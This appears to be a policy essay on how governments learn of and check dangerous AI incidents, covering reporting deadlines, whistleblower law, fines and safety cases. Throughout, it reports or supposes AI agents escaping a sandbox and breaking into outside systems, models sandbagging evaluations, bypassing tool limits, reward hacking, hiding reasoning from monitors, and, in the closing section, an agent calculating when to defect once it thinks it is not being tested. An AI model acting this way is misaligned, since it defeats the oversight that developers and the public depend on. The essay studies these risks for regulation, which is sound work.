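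The intrusion doesn't fit the other three clauses, because nobody was hurt and the harm fell far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI's duty to report what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" to California may therefore depend on whether a forged token counts as deception. OpenAI may have filed a report anyway, but the public wouldn't necessarily know, because the act exempts these reports from public-records requests.

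The visa applications meet almost none of the clause's elements. If they misled anyone, it was the State Department, not the developer. Another behaviour in Anthropic's report comes closer. Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. That at least bypassed one of the developer's controls, but it posed no catastrophic risk.

Sandbagging fits the purpose of the clause best but is also the hardest to report, because the 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. A developer who sees a score of 27 has not discovered sandbagging, and a score of 44 without the cues only gives grounds for suspicion. The act doesn't specify how sure the developer must be before the deadline starts to run, so a cautious company could investigate for months without missing it.

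Because of the exception for evaluations, a developer also need not report that a model held back in an experiment designed to elicit sandbagging, however alarming the result. There is a good reason for this, since companies might stop running such tests if they had to report every positive result to the government. But the developer would have direct evidence that its model will deceive it under some conditions, and the state might learn of this only through the quarterly summary on internal use, if at all.

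### Deception of everyone else

The clause covers only deception "against the frontier developer". Suppose a software firm sells the laboratory assistant built on the pathogen model, and the assistant tells the firm that it screened every order for dangerous materials when it screened none. The clause doesn't apply, because the firm is a deployer. It also doesn't apply if the assistant lies to the scientist using it.

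The clause doesn't cover deceiving an outside evaluator either, unless the model misleads the developer in the process. This omission is strange because lawmakers increasingly rely on evaluators to catch what developers miss. The clause also doesn't cover what Mythos 5 did during the UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluation, when it used fake accounts to target an outside software developer.

Deployers and victims can still report what they see. California's office must set up a reporting channel open to the public, so Hugging Face could have used it. But the office must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from anyone else.

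The legislature could fix much of this by extending the clause to deception of deployers, evaluators and public authorities, and by dropping the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury. Extending the clause to deception of users is harder, because a great many people complain about chatbots' false answers and most of those answers are mistakes. The duty to report deception of users could be limited to cases where the developer finds a systematic pattern that meets the rest of the definition.

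### How long developers have

The main deadlines differ in their length, in what starts the clock and in who receives the report.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report |
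| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" under the Act, and between 2 and 15 days under the Code | The AI Office |
| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incident that a public company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The public |

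Under the EU Code, the deadline for reporting an incident depends on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that the securities rule covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the company. The rule exists to protect investors, so a model that deceived its developer without affecting the company's finances would probably not trigger it. It doesn't apply to companies whose shares aren't publicly traded.

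The OpenAI case shows how much depends on when the clock starts. The next table takes four dates on which someone at OpenAI learned something and asks when a report would have been due if that date counted as the discovery of a reportable incident. (It applies New York's deadline as if it were already in force.)

| What OpenAI staff learned | California, 15 days | New York, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days |
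|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents have forbidden internet access | 10 June | 29 May | 31 May |
| 27 June: an alert leads to agents in a cybersecurity test | 12 July | 30 June | 2 July |
| 5 July: agents have taken over Artifactory | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
| 19 July: there is suspicious internal activity | 3 August | 22 July | 24 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. If the reporting period began on 19 July, even New York's 72-hour deadline would have come too late to help. If it began on 27 June, New York's deadline would have fallen ten days before the attack and California's during it. If the alarm in May counted, even the longest deadline would have given officials a month's warning. A legislature that wants early warning should therefore spend at least as much effort on defining discovery as on shortening the deadline. It could start the reporting period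 when any employee has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, so that a company gains no time when its staff are slow to tell management.

Very short deadlines often produce incomplete reports. OpenAI called its findings of 21 July preliminary, and by 28 July it had found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. SB 53 lets a developer amend its report, but a better rule might require a short report within a day or two and a full one later.

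The EU rules have a different weakness. The Next Web points out that the AI Act's reporting duty applies only after a developer has placed a model on the market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never placed there. The duty might still have applied through GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was available in Europe at the time. California's law covers both released and unreleased frontier models, and its reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

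### The White House demands immediate reports

Washington had left this question open for most of 2026. In early September, the administration was preparing a framework for advanced AI that did not include a process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The news of the visa applications broke a month later. On 9 October, Curi and colleagues published a statement by the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. The leaders said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat, and that this process "is not optional".

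Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The statement cites no statute or regulation as the source of that power, though the federal government normally creates duties for private companies through one or the other. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, apparently the voluntary White House accord, but the demand also applies to companies that never signed it. Curi and colleagues note that the statement left unclear what would happen to a company that didn't comply.

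The demand also doesn't define an incident, so a company can't tell whether it covers a model that used a URL shortener to get around a limit. "Immediately" could mean on first suspicion or after an investigation. Anthropic took a week or two to report the visa applications. That delay would have been acceptable in California if the applications had been reportable there, but the task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

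Companies still have reasons to comply. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Merken and Scarcella explain that the commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI by concealing known weaknesses. Another leader, Emil Michael, is an undersecretary at the Pentagon, which could matter to a company that wants defence contracts. But this pressure is not a legal duty to report, and a different administration could quickly drop it.

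The task force may yet produce something firmer. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan writes that Michael will build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

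Under an overlooked provision of SB 53, a well-drafted federal guideline could become enforceable against companies that choose to follow it, even without an act of Congress. California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. The October statement has far too little detail to qualify for designation.

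### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as the escape on 26 May. Probably none of the rules in the table of deadlines required OpenAI to report that escape. Merken and Scarcella describe the same gap in American law generally, where a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. A bill in Congress would require reports of dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

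Near misses deserve attention because OpenAI had several. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company overlooked them or failed to act on them, and OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. Part of the problem was that the information was spread among different people. One team had seen the message board in May, the on-call staff had traced an alert to it in June, and the people in charge of incident response did not understand its significance in July. A duty to report outside the company would have forced someone at OpenAI to combine this information. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response.

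A regulator that collected near misses from several developers could also spot shared causes. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. In one case an agent used a security flaw to read the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and got the reward. Other developers train agents in similar ways and would benefit from knowing this before their own agents escape.

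Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A reporting system for AI would need similar protections. Without them, a company might avoid looking closely for near misses, since any it records could later be used against it in court.

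If developers reported every incident separately, the office receiving the reports would soon stop reading them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports that METR found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating in its own evaluations of models that developers had shared with it. Developers could instead report an event individually only if a model defeated a real safeguard or acted on someone else's system without permission, and count all other events in a regular summary. Under this rule, the failed attack of 8 May would only be counted in the summary, while the escape on 26 May and the visa applications would each get a report.

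### Who gets to read the reports

California keeps incident reports confidential. The attorney general or the emergency services office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027, the public will get at most an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office will struggle to include useful detail without making the companies involved recognisable.

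Keeping incident reports confidential makes companies more willing to be frank and withholds details that would help attackers. But someone whose systems a model has entered needs to know at once, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell them. State data-breach laws do require notice, but only when certain kinds of personal information are exposed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a legal duty to publish agents' traces, the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publishing full traces could reveal working attacks, though publishing edited versions after the flaws are fixed would avoid most of that problem.

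OpenAI voluntarily published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, about five weeks after the first disclosure, and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood came out with it. However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two organisations to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The independent review therefore left out the warning signs of May and June, OpenAI's decision to let the test continue, and everything between the attack and its discovery on 19 July. After a serious incident, a regulator should set the period that outside investigators cover, because a company has an interest in leaving out its own missed chances.

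### Collecting incidents without the companies' help

Researchers can gather some incidents from public sources. METR had an AI agent search public documents and kept the 24 incidents that were described in enough detail. METR believes most of these happened in real use. It added two incidents that companies had shared anonymously and the most interesting cases of cheating from its own evaluations.

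Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen of the Anthropic incidents involved a single model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had described more cases in detail, and a developer that published nothing would not appear in the collection, so the counts don't show how often each developer's models misbehave.

Users' own posts are another source. In early 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected hundreds of apparent scheming incidents that people had shared online. This approach doesn't depend on what developers choose to disclose, and it can capture the deception of users and deployers that SB 53 doesn't cover. But users may edit their screenshots or leave out the instruction that prompted the behaviour. People also post what is strange or funny, so the collection relies on striking anecdotes, a weakness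 that Summerfield and colleagues criticised in research on scheming.

Searches on this scale need an automatic filter, and even a good filter produces many false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose a filter screens 100,000 posts, of which 300 show real scheming. If it catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 270 real cases and 997 false ones. Only about a fifth of the flagged posts show real scheming, so the count is unreliable until people have checked them. Even a careful reader often can't tell scheming from a mistake without the full transcript.

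Trends in counts of incidents reported in public posts are hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that models scheme more often, that more people use agents, or that posting about misbehaving agents has become fashionable. To estimate a rate, researchers would need the total number of conversations or agent runs, which developers hold. The counts also miss the most successful deceptions, because users can't report what they don't notice. A search of public posts would not have found the agents' message board inside OpenAI in May either, since only OpenAI's staff could see it.

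## Checking companies' statements: whistleblowers, inspections and penalties

Until Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems, only OpenAI's own staff could have told a regulator that the company's agents were escaping. To check what developers say, a regulator therefore needs insiders who are willing to talk or the power to inspect the companies itself. It also needs penalties large enough to deter concealment.

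### The second half of "trust but verify"

SB 53's "trust but verify" design, in which companies disclose information and the government checks it, comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie guide to the law, see the design as a way to produce evidence for better-informed policy later. Disclosure is largely in place, but they write that for the checking, California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

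To check the pathogen developer's published score of 27, an official would have to understand how such tests fail, read the transcripts, rerun the test without the cues that revealed it was a test, and question the people who ran the original.

| What checking needs | What California has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | The emergency services office, which receives the reports, and the attorney general's lawyers | A division devoted to AI |
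| Records | Safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | A rule that developers keep test transcripts and logs for inspection |
| Access to models | Whatever a developer grants or a court orders | A right to run the state's own tests |
| A power to ask questions | The attorney general's subpoenas | A similar power under SB 53 for the office that reads the reports |

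The emergency services office is large but mainly handles earthquakes, fires and floods. A California Senate Budget Committee paper lists 1,914 positions for 2026-27 and nine divisions, none of which has AI in its name. The office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie guide. Two other contributors to the guide have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests there is competition for such people.

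The attorney general can compel a company to answer questions, but first has to know that there is something to ask about. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Their account drew on news reports and Hugging Face's technical findings. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), eleven weeks after the attack ended.

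Outsiders can check some company statements using only published documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own safety framework. The dispute was partly over what the framework's wording required. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Comparing a company's actions with its published commitments can show that it broke a written promise, but not whether its published test results are true.

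Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and request access to the source code. It can fine a developer solely for refusing or for supplying misleading information. An official with these powers could rerun the pathogen test without the cues and get the score of 44.

California may move towards requiring independent checks on AI developers. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further state laws, one creating a voluntary scheme of state-recognised auditors and the other a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. But on 18 September, Governor Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on compulsory independent verification and on placing auditors inside companies.

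### Whom whistleblower laws protect

An insider can tell the attorney general which document to ask for, but takes a risk in doing so. Legislators have dealt with that risk in different ways. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive is older than the AI Act but has covered breaches of it since August 2026.

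| | SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members, among others |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology | A breach of EU law in the areas the directive covers |
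| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company | The company or the authorities, and the public if they fail to act or the danger is imminent |
| Remedies | Court orders, damages and legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Set by national law, with the employer having to justify a dismissal |

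SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025).

A contractor who writes test questions for the pathogen developer might know about the 44 when the company has published only the 27. SB 53 does not protect contractors, and it wouldn't protect a salesperson who had seen the same email. The federal bill would protect both. The EU directive could too, but it works through national employment law, so it may be little use to someone who loses a job in San Francisco.

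Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members, and Newsom's experts had recommended protecting all employees and contractors. The legislature narrowed the text in early September 2025. The San Francisco Public Press compared the result with federal law for aviation, cars and railways, which protects any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the paper that companies feared for their trade secrets and that some insiders might use a broad protection unfairly. The concern about secrets is weaker because the act protects reports to officials, not leaks to the press, and because employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to a California Legislature summary.

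The paper also concludes that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, the act protects only reports of harm that has already happened, but this goes too far. To be protected, an employee in a covered job needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists or that the company has violated the act, and a false statement about catastrophic risk is a violation whether or not anyone has been hurt. However, a reported danger must meet the act's definition of catastrophic, and few engineers can judge that from one odd transcript.

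Older laws fill part of the gap. California has long protected any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities, so the salesperson could report the misleading score as a violation of SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies whose disclosures concern securities fraud. Anthropic's staff may have gained this protection when the company went public this autumn. A Californian without a safety role who reports a danger that breaks no law still has little legal protection. New York's general whistleblower law covers such reports if the employee reasonably believes the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific.

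These measures may not outweigh the money employees could lose by speaking out. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in 2024, told a Senate hearing that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 protects pay and benefits, but the San Francisco Public Press notes that it does not mention equity.

### What insiders revealed in 2026

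OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the beginning of October, two days after its president signed the White House accord. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for its review of the Hugging Face incident, says OpenAI gave only an oral explanation, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, using access that its IT department had failed to remove. OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and it has not connected the dismissals to METR or the incident. It hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

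Even if Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 might not help. METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI, so the act does not protect conversations with it. The legislature could extend the protection to conversations with outside evaluators, at least when the developer has engaged them. Otherwise employees take a risk if they answer an evaluator's questions too fully, and they can avoid it by answering vaguely. The three former employees warn in an open letter that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak.

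Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treat the dismissals as evidence against self-regulation. They support AI whistleblowers, so they aren't neutral, but they point to a series of OpenAI incidents, involving a German-language wiki, Australia's Medicare and American government websites, that became public only after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI kept at least one of these incidents quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The delay supports their complaint about slow disclosure, though the incident didn't come to light through a whistleblower.

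In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen other insiders anonymously described internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be sold safely. Some said that the most advanced of these models had hidden their reasoning altogether, or had written a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. A regulator would want to see the transcripts behind that claim. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurts the company.

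The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures made this way. AIWI also followed six people who eventually put their names to their disclosures. Three of them founded organisations that work on AI accountability, one still works for the company, and one won legal vindication but can't find a job.

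Some of the year's accounts were warnings rather than disclosures. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September, warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, and was due to testify to New York City Council on 5 October (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Such warnings may persuade legislators, but they give investigators nothing to check. In a letter of 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" when they asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, but they did not include whistleblower protection in their minimum demands.

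### What insiders cannot know

Suppose 20 employees know about the 44, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If fear of dismissal, after seeing it happen elsewhere, cut each person's chance to 2%, the overall chance would fall to 33%. But if the developer had never removed the cues, all 20 would honestly believe the 27, and even the best whistleblower law would not help because they would have no 44 to report.

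An insider in that position could still report facts about the testing, such as that the team had only two days, or that a manager refused to pay for a run without the cues. An inspector could use these facts to decide where to look. It is less clear whether the law protects the person who reports them, because two days of testing may not break any promise in the company's framework, and a feeling that a clean result is too good to be true may not amount to reasonable cause.

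The problem will probably grow. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety schemes would then stop working. An employee with good reason to fear this may have no specific deception to report.

Inspectors can find some things that no employee knows. An inspector with access to all of OpenAI's logs might have put together the warning signs that its staff saw only in pieces. Logs are less useful for checking a model that behaves well whenever it suspects that someone is watching, because they will mostly show good behaviour. To check such a model, inspectors need the right to run their own controlled comparisons, which SB 53 does not give them.

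### When concealment pays

A fine deters a company that does know the truth from concealing it when the chance of detection times the fine exceeds the gain from concealment. If the chance of detection is 50% and the fine is $1 million, the expected fine is $500,000, so the fine deters concealment only when the company would gain less than that. If hiding the 44 let the pathogen developer launch a month early and earn an extra $20 million, the fine would have to be more than $40 million at the same chance of detection.

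California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Late amendments cut it from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York and Illinois cannot fine anyone until their laws take effect in January. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows what these maximum fines deter, assuming a developer with a turnover of $20 billion for the EU.

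| Maximum fine | Gains deterred at a 50% chance of detection | Gains deterred at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | Below $500,000 | Below $100,000 |
| New York, first violation, $1 million | Below $500,000 | Below $100,000 |
| New York, later violation, $3 million | Below $1.5 million | Below $300,000 |
| EU, 3% of turnover, here $600 million | Below $300 million | Below $60 million |

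Only the European maximum fine is large relative to a frontier developer's business. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a $600 million fine for a late document is unlikely.

Better detection can substitute for bigger fines. Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% raises the expected fine as much as multiplying the fine by five. American securities law encourages detection by paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no such reward, and a share of its fines would be a weak incentive. Even 30% of the maximum fine is $300,000, which may be much less than the equity a senior researcher puts at risk by reporting.

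The formula leaves out several costs to the company. A developer that repeats a false claim may commit a new violation each time, although it would take more than 40 violations at California's maximum to pass $40 million. Damage to its reputation could cost more than the fine. If exposure also cost the pathogen developer $45 million in contracts, the total would be enough to deter it, and the state's fine would make up only about 2% of that total. But customers can react only to what they learn, and California keeps much of the evidence confidential. A dismissed whistleblower can also sue under SB 53, and shareholders of a listed developer may sue if false safety claims misled them.

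Large penalties can also backfire. A company that has already hidden something has more to lose by confessing, and its managers may tell staff to put less in writing. A much smaller fine for developers that promptly correct their own statements would reduce this problem.

Penalties can punish carelessness, which makes it expensive for a developer not to look for problems, though they can't deter it from concealing problems it doesn't know about. The EU's fines apply to developers that break the rules "intentionally or negligently". SB 53 has some of the same effect because it excuses false statements only if they were both honest and reasonable.

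Consumer-protection law is stricter on this point. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them, without proving that the company meant to deceive. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. A developer that advertised its model as unable to help with pathogens would have to show that a score of 27, from a test the model might have recognised, was good enough evidence. The penalties are weak because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order, and breaking the order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites reports from the end of September that the commission was likely to escalate an investigation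 of OpenAI and other developers.

States have similar laws and have started to use them. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company had launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings (Faegre Drinker (2026)). California followed in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

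The complaint's heading cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The unfair-competition law allows penalties of only up to $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each customer who received a false claim as a separate violation. At that rate, false claims to 16,000 customers could bring $40 million in penalties.

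## Government approval, safety standards and limits on development

A court can penalise a false safety claim only after a company has made it, and often only after people have relied on it. Under an approval rule, the company has to convince somebody that the model is safe before anyone uses it. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models a few years ago, before Washington turned against regulation. Members of Congress have now revived the idea with three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

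### Who has to prove what

Under the state disclosure laws, the developer of the pathogen model doesn't need permission to release it. A power to block releases is weaker if the government has to prove the danger. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Proposes AI Safety Bill With Strict Death Threshold* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it risked 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and only with a judge's approval. A score of 27 would have given officials little evidence to show the judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*,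 reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Judges still have a role, because an official might block a model for political reasons, but a court could review the decision afterwards instead of having to approve it first.

A licensing law shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which has to show that its model is safe enough. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose evaluators examine 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and reach no verdict on 60 of the dangerous ones and 180 of the safe ones because those models seem to have recognised the test. Approving all 240 would release 60 dangerous models, while holding them all back would delay 180 safe ones. Holding them back is the better rule if releasing a dangerous model does more than three times as much harm as delaying a safe one. That is surely true of models that could help someone make a pathogen,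 but it may not be true of models whose worst failing is flattery.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which a model's release goes ahead if the government misses its deadline for testing it. It points out that this plan can constrain releases only to the extent that the testing agency, CAISI, has the staff and tools to keep up. A model that seems to recognise its tests takes longer to assess, so it would be more likely to be released just because the deadline had passed. The law could let evaluators extend the deadline when they give a reason that a court can check.

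### Safety cases

In other industries, the standard way to ask for permission is to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain adopted the method for offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Under regulations made in 1992, operators needed the safety regulator to accept a safety case for each installation.

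In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) propose a similar approach for frontier AI. Developers would identify the hazards, describe their safeguards and argue that the model will not cross certain limits. The government would set the limits and employ experts to examine the argument. One advantage is that people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree on the procedure, because the argument is easy to make for a weak model and gets harder as models improve.

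The developer of the pathogen model might argue as follows:

1. A model needs the knowledge covered by the 100 questions to be of real help in making a pathogen.
2. This model got 27 right, about what guessing would produce.
3. The model answered as well as it could.
4. It therefore lacks the knowledge, and releasing it adds no serious risk.

Step 3 fails if the model may be misleading its testers, and the conclusion no longer follows even if the questions are excellent and the score is accurate. A developer can leave the premise that the model is not misleading its testers unstated in a transparency report, but has to include it in a safety case, where a regulator can ask what supports it. In this example, the developer would have to explain why the score rose to 44 once the test cues were gone.

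*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the argument above an inability argument and describes several alternatives. A developer can argue that the model is trustworthy and would not do harm even if it could. Most of the evidence for that comes from the model's behaviour in tests, so a deceptive model undermines it in the same way. A developer can also rely on the judgement of another AI system that has proved credible, but then has to show that this system isn't deceptive either.

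A control argument suits a deceptive model better. The developer assumes that the model has the dangerous skill and may try to use it, and tries to show that the safeguards would prevent harm anyway. To test the safeguards, researchers instruct a model to get past them and count how often it succeeds. UK AISI's sandbox tests provide this kind of evidence, and the escapes that went unnoticed in them show that the argument can fail too. Sandbagging is still a problem, because a model that holds back when it plays the attacker makes the safeguards look better than they are. Testers can partly make up for this by adding human attackers and giving them advantages that the model wouldn't have.

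Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case missed the hazard because they widely assumed that the aircraft was safe after decades of flying. A developer whose last five models passed their tests could easily make the same mistake. Regulators therefore need staff whose job is to find the weakest premise in a safety case, and who can reject the case when they find it.

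### Agents that nobody can safely test

Some systems may have no acceptable safety case. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue this about long-term planning agents, which choose the plan they estimate will best serve a goal over a long period. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable ones.

Suppose developers train an agent to maximise a reward that people can withhold. An agent that plans well enough will find that it can secure more reward by removing people's control over the reward, if it ever gets the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to capable long-term planners generally, since people could also interfere with most other goals.

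Critics can reply, as the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants rewards. Hägele and colleagues also found that failures become less coherent over longer tasks, which is evidence against the idea that today's models pursue hidden long-term goals. Both are serious points about present systems, but they are less reassuring about the agents in the paper, because a developer that builds a reliable long-term planner will have trained away much of that incoherence.

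The next premise is that such an agent behaves well while people are testing it. Agents so far recognize tests imperfectly, as UK AISI's comparison of coding transcripts showed, but an agent doesn't have to be sure it is being tested to behave well. Suppose it values a successful escape at 1 and counts being caught as a loss of 9, because its developer would retrain it. If *q* is the chance that the situation is a test, trying to escape is worthwhile only when (1 − *q*) × 1 is greater than *q* × 9, which means *q* must be below 10%. An agent that can't tell tests from reality, and thinks either equally likely, would therefore behave well in both and wait for an opportunity that testers are unlikely to have staged.

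Real models are not that careful. Mythos 5 attacked real targets after concluding, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. Testers can find mistakes like this, so testing remains more useful than the argument suggests as long as models keep making them. Testers can't count on the mistakes continuing, though, because developers are trying to make models reason better.

If the agent behaves well whenever it lacks a real opportunity to misbehave, testers would have to give it one, and the premise here is that doing so is dangerous. A real opportunity can be small, though. For example, a tester could leave an agent the password to a real account with $500 in it. This would mainly catch impatient agents, because a patient one would leave the money alone. Researchers can also test weaker versions of a model and extrapolate, though the behaviour may appear only above a certain level of skill.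 The Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test of hacking skill, gives the premise limited support, since the harm was small and the agents were not trying to escape human control for good.

The argument also assumes that investigators have no good substitute for watching what an agent does. Cohen and colleagues claim only that empirical testing is "unlikely to uncover these dangerous tendencies". If investigators could read an agent's plans from its internal computations, they wouldn't need to give it a real opportunity to act on them. Current methods fall well short of that, but this still looks like the premise most likely to become false.

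The conclusion that nobody should build these agents because nobody can test them depends partly on values. A ban would give up whatever good the agents would do, and developers in other countries might build them anyway. A ban based on ability would also be hard to apply, because an agent that can hide its intentions in a test may hide its abilities too, leaving an inspector unable to tell whether the ban covers it. The paper proposes stringent controls on the resources needed to build such agents. Resources are easier to verify, since a model cannot hide the data centre used to train it. But as algorithms improve, developers need less computing power each year to reach the same ability, so the limit would have to fall over time.

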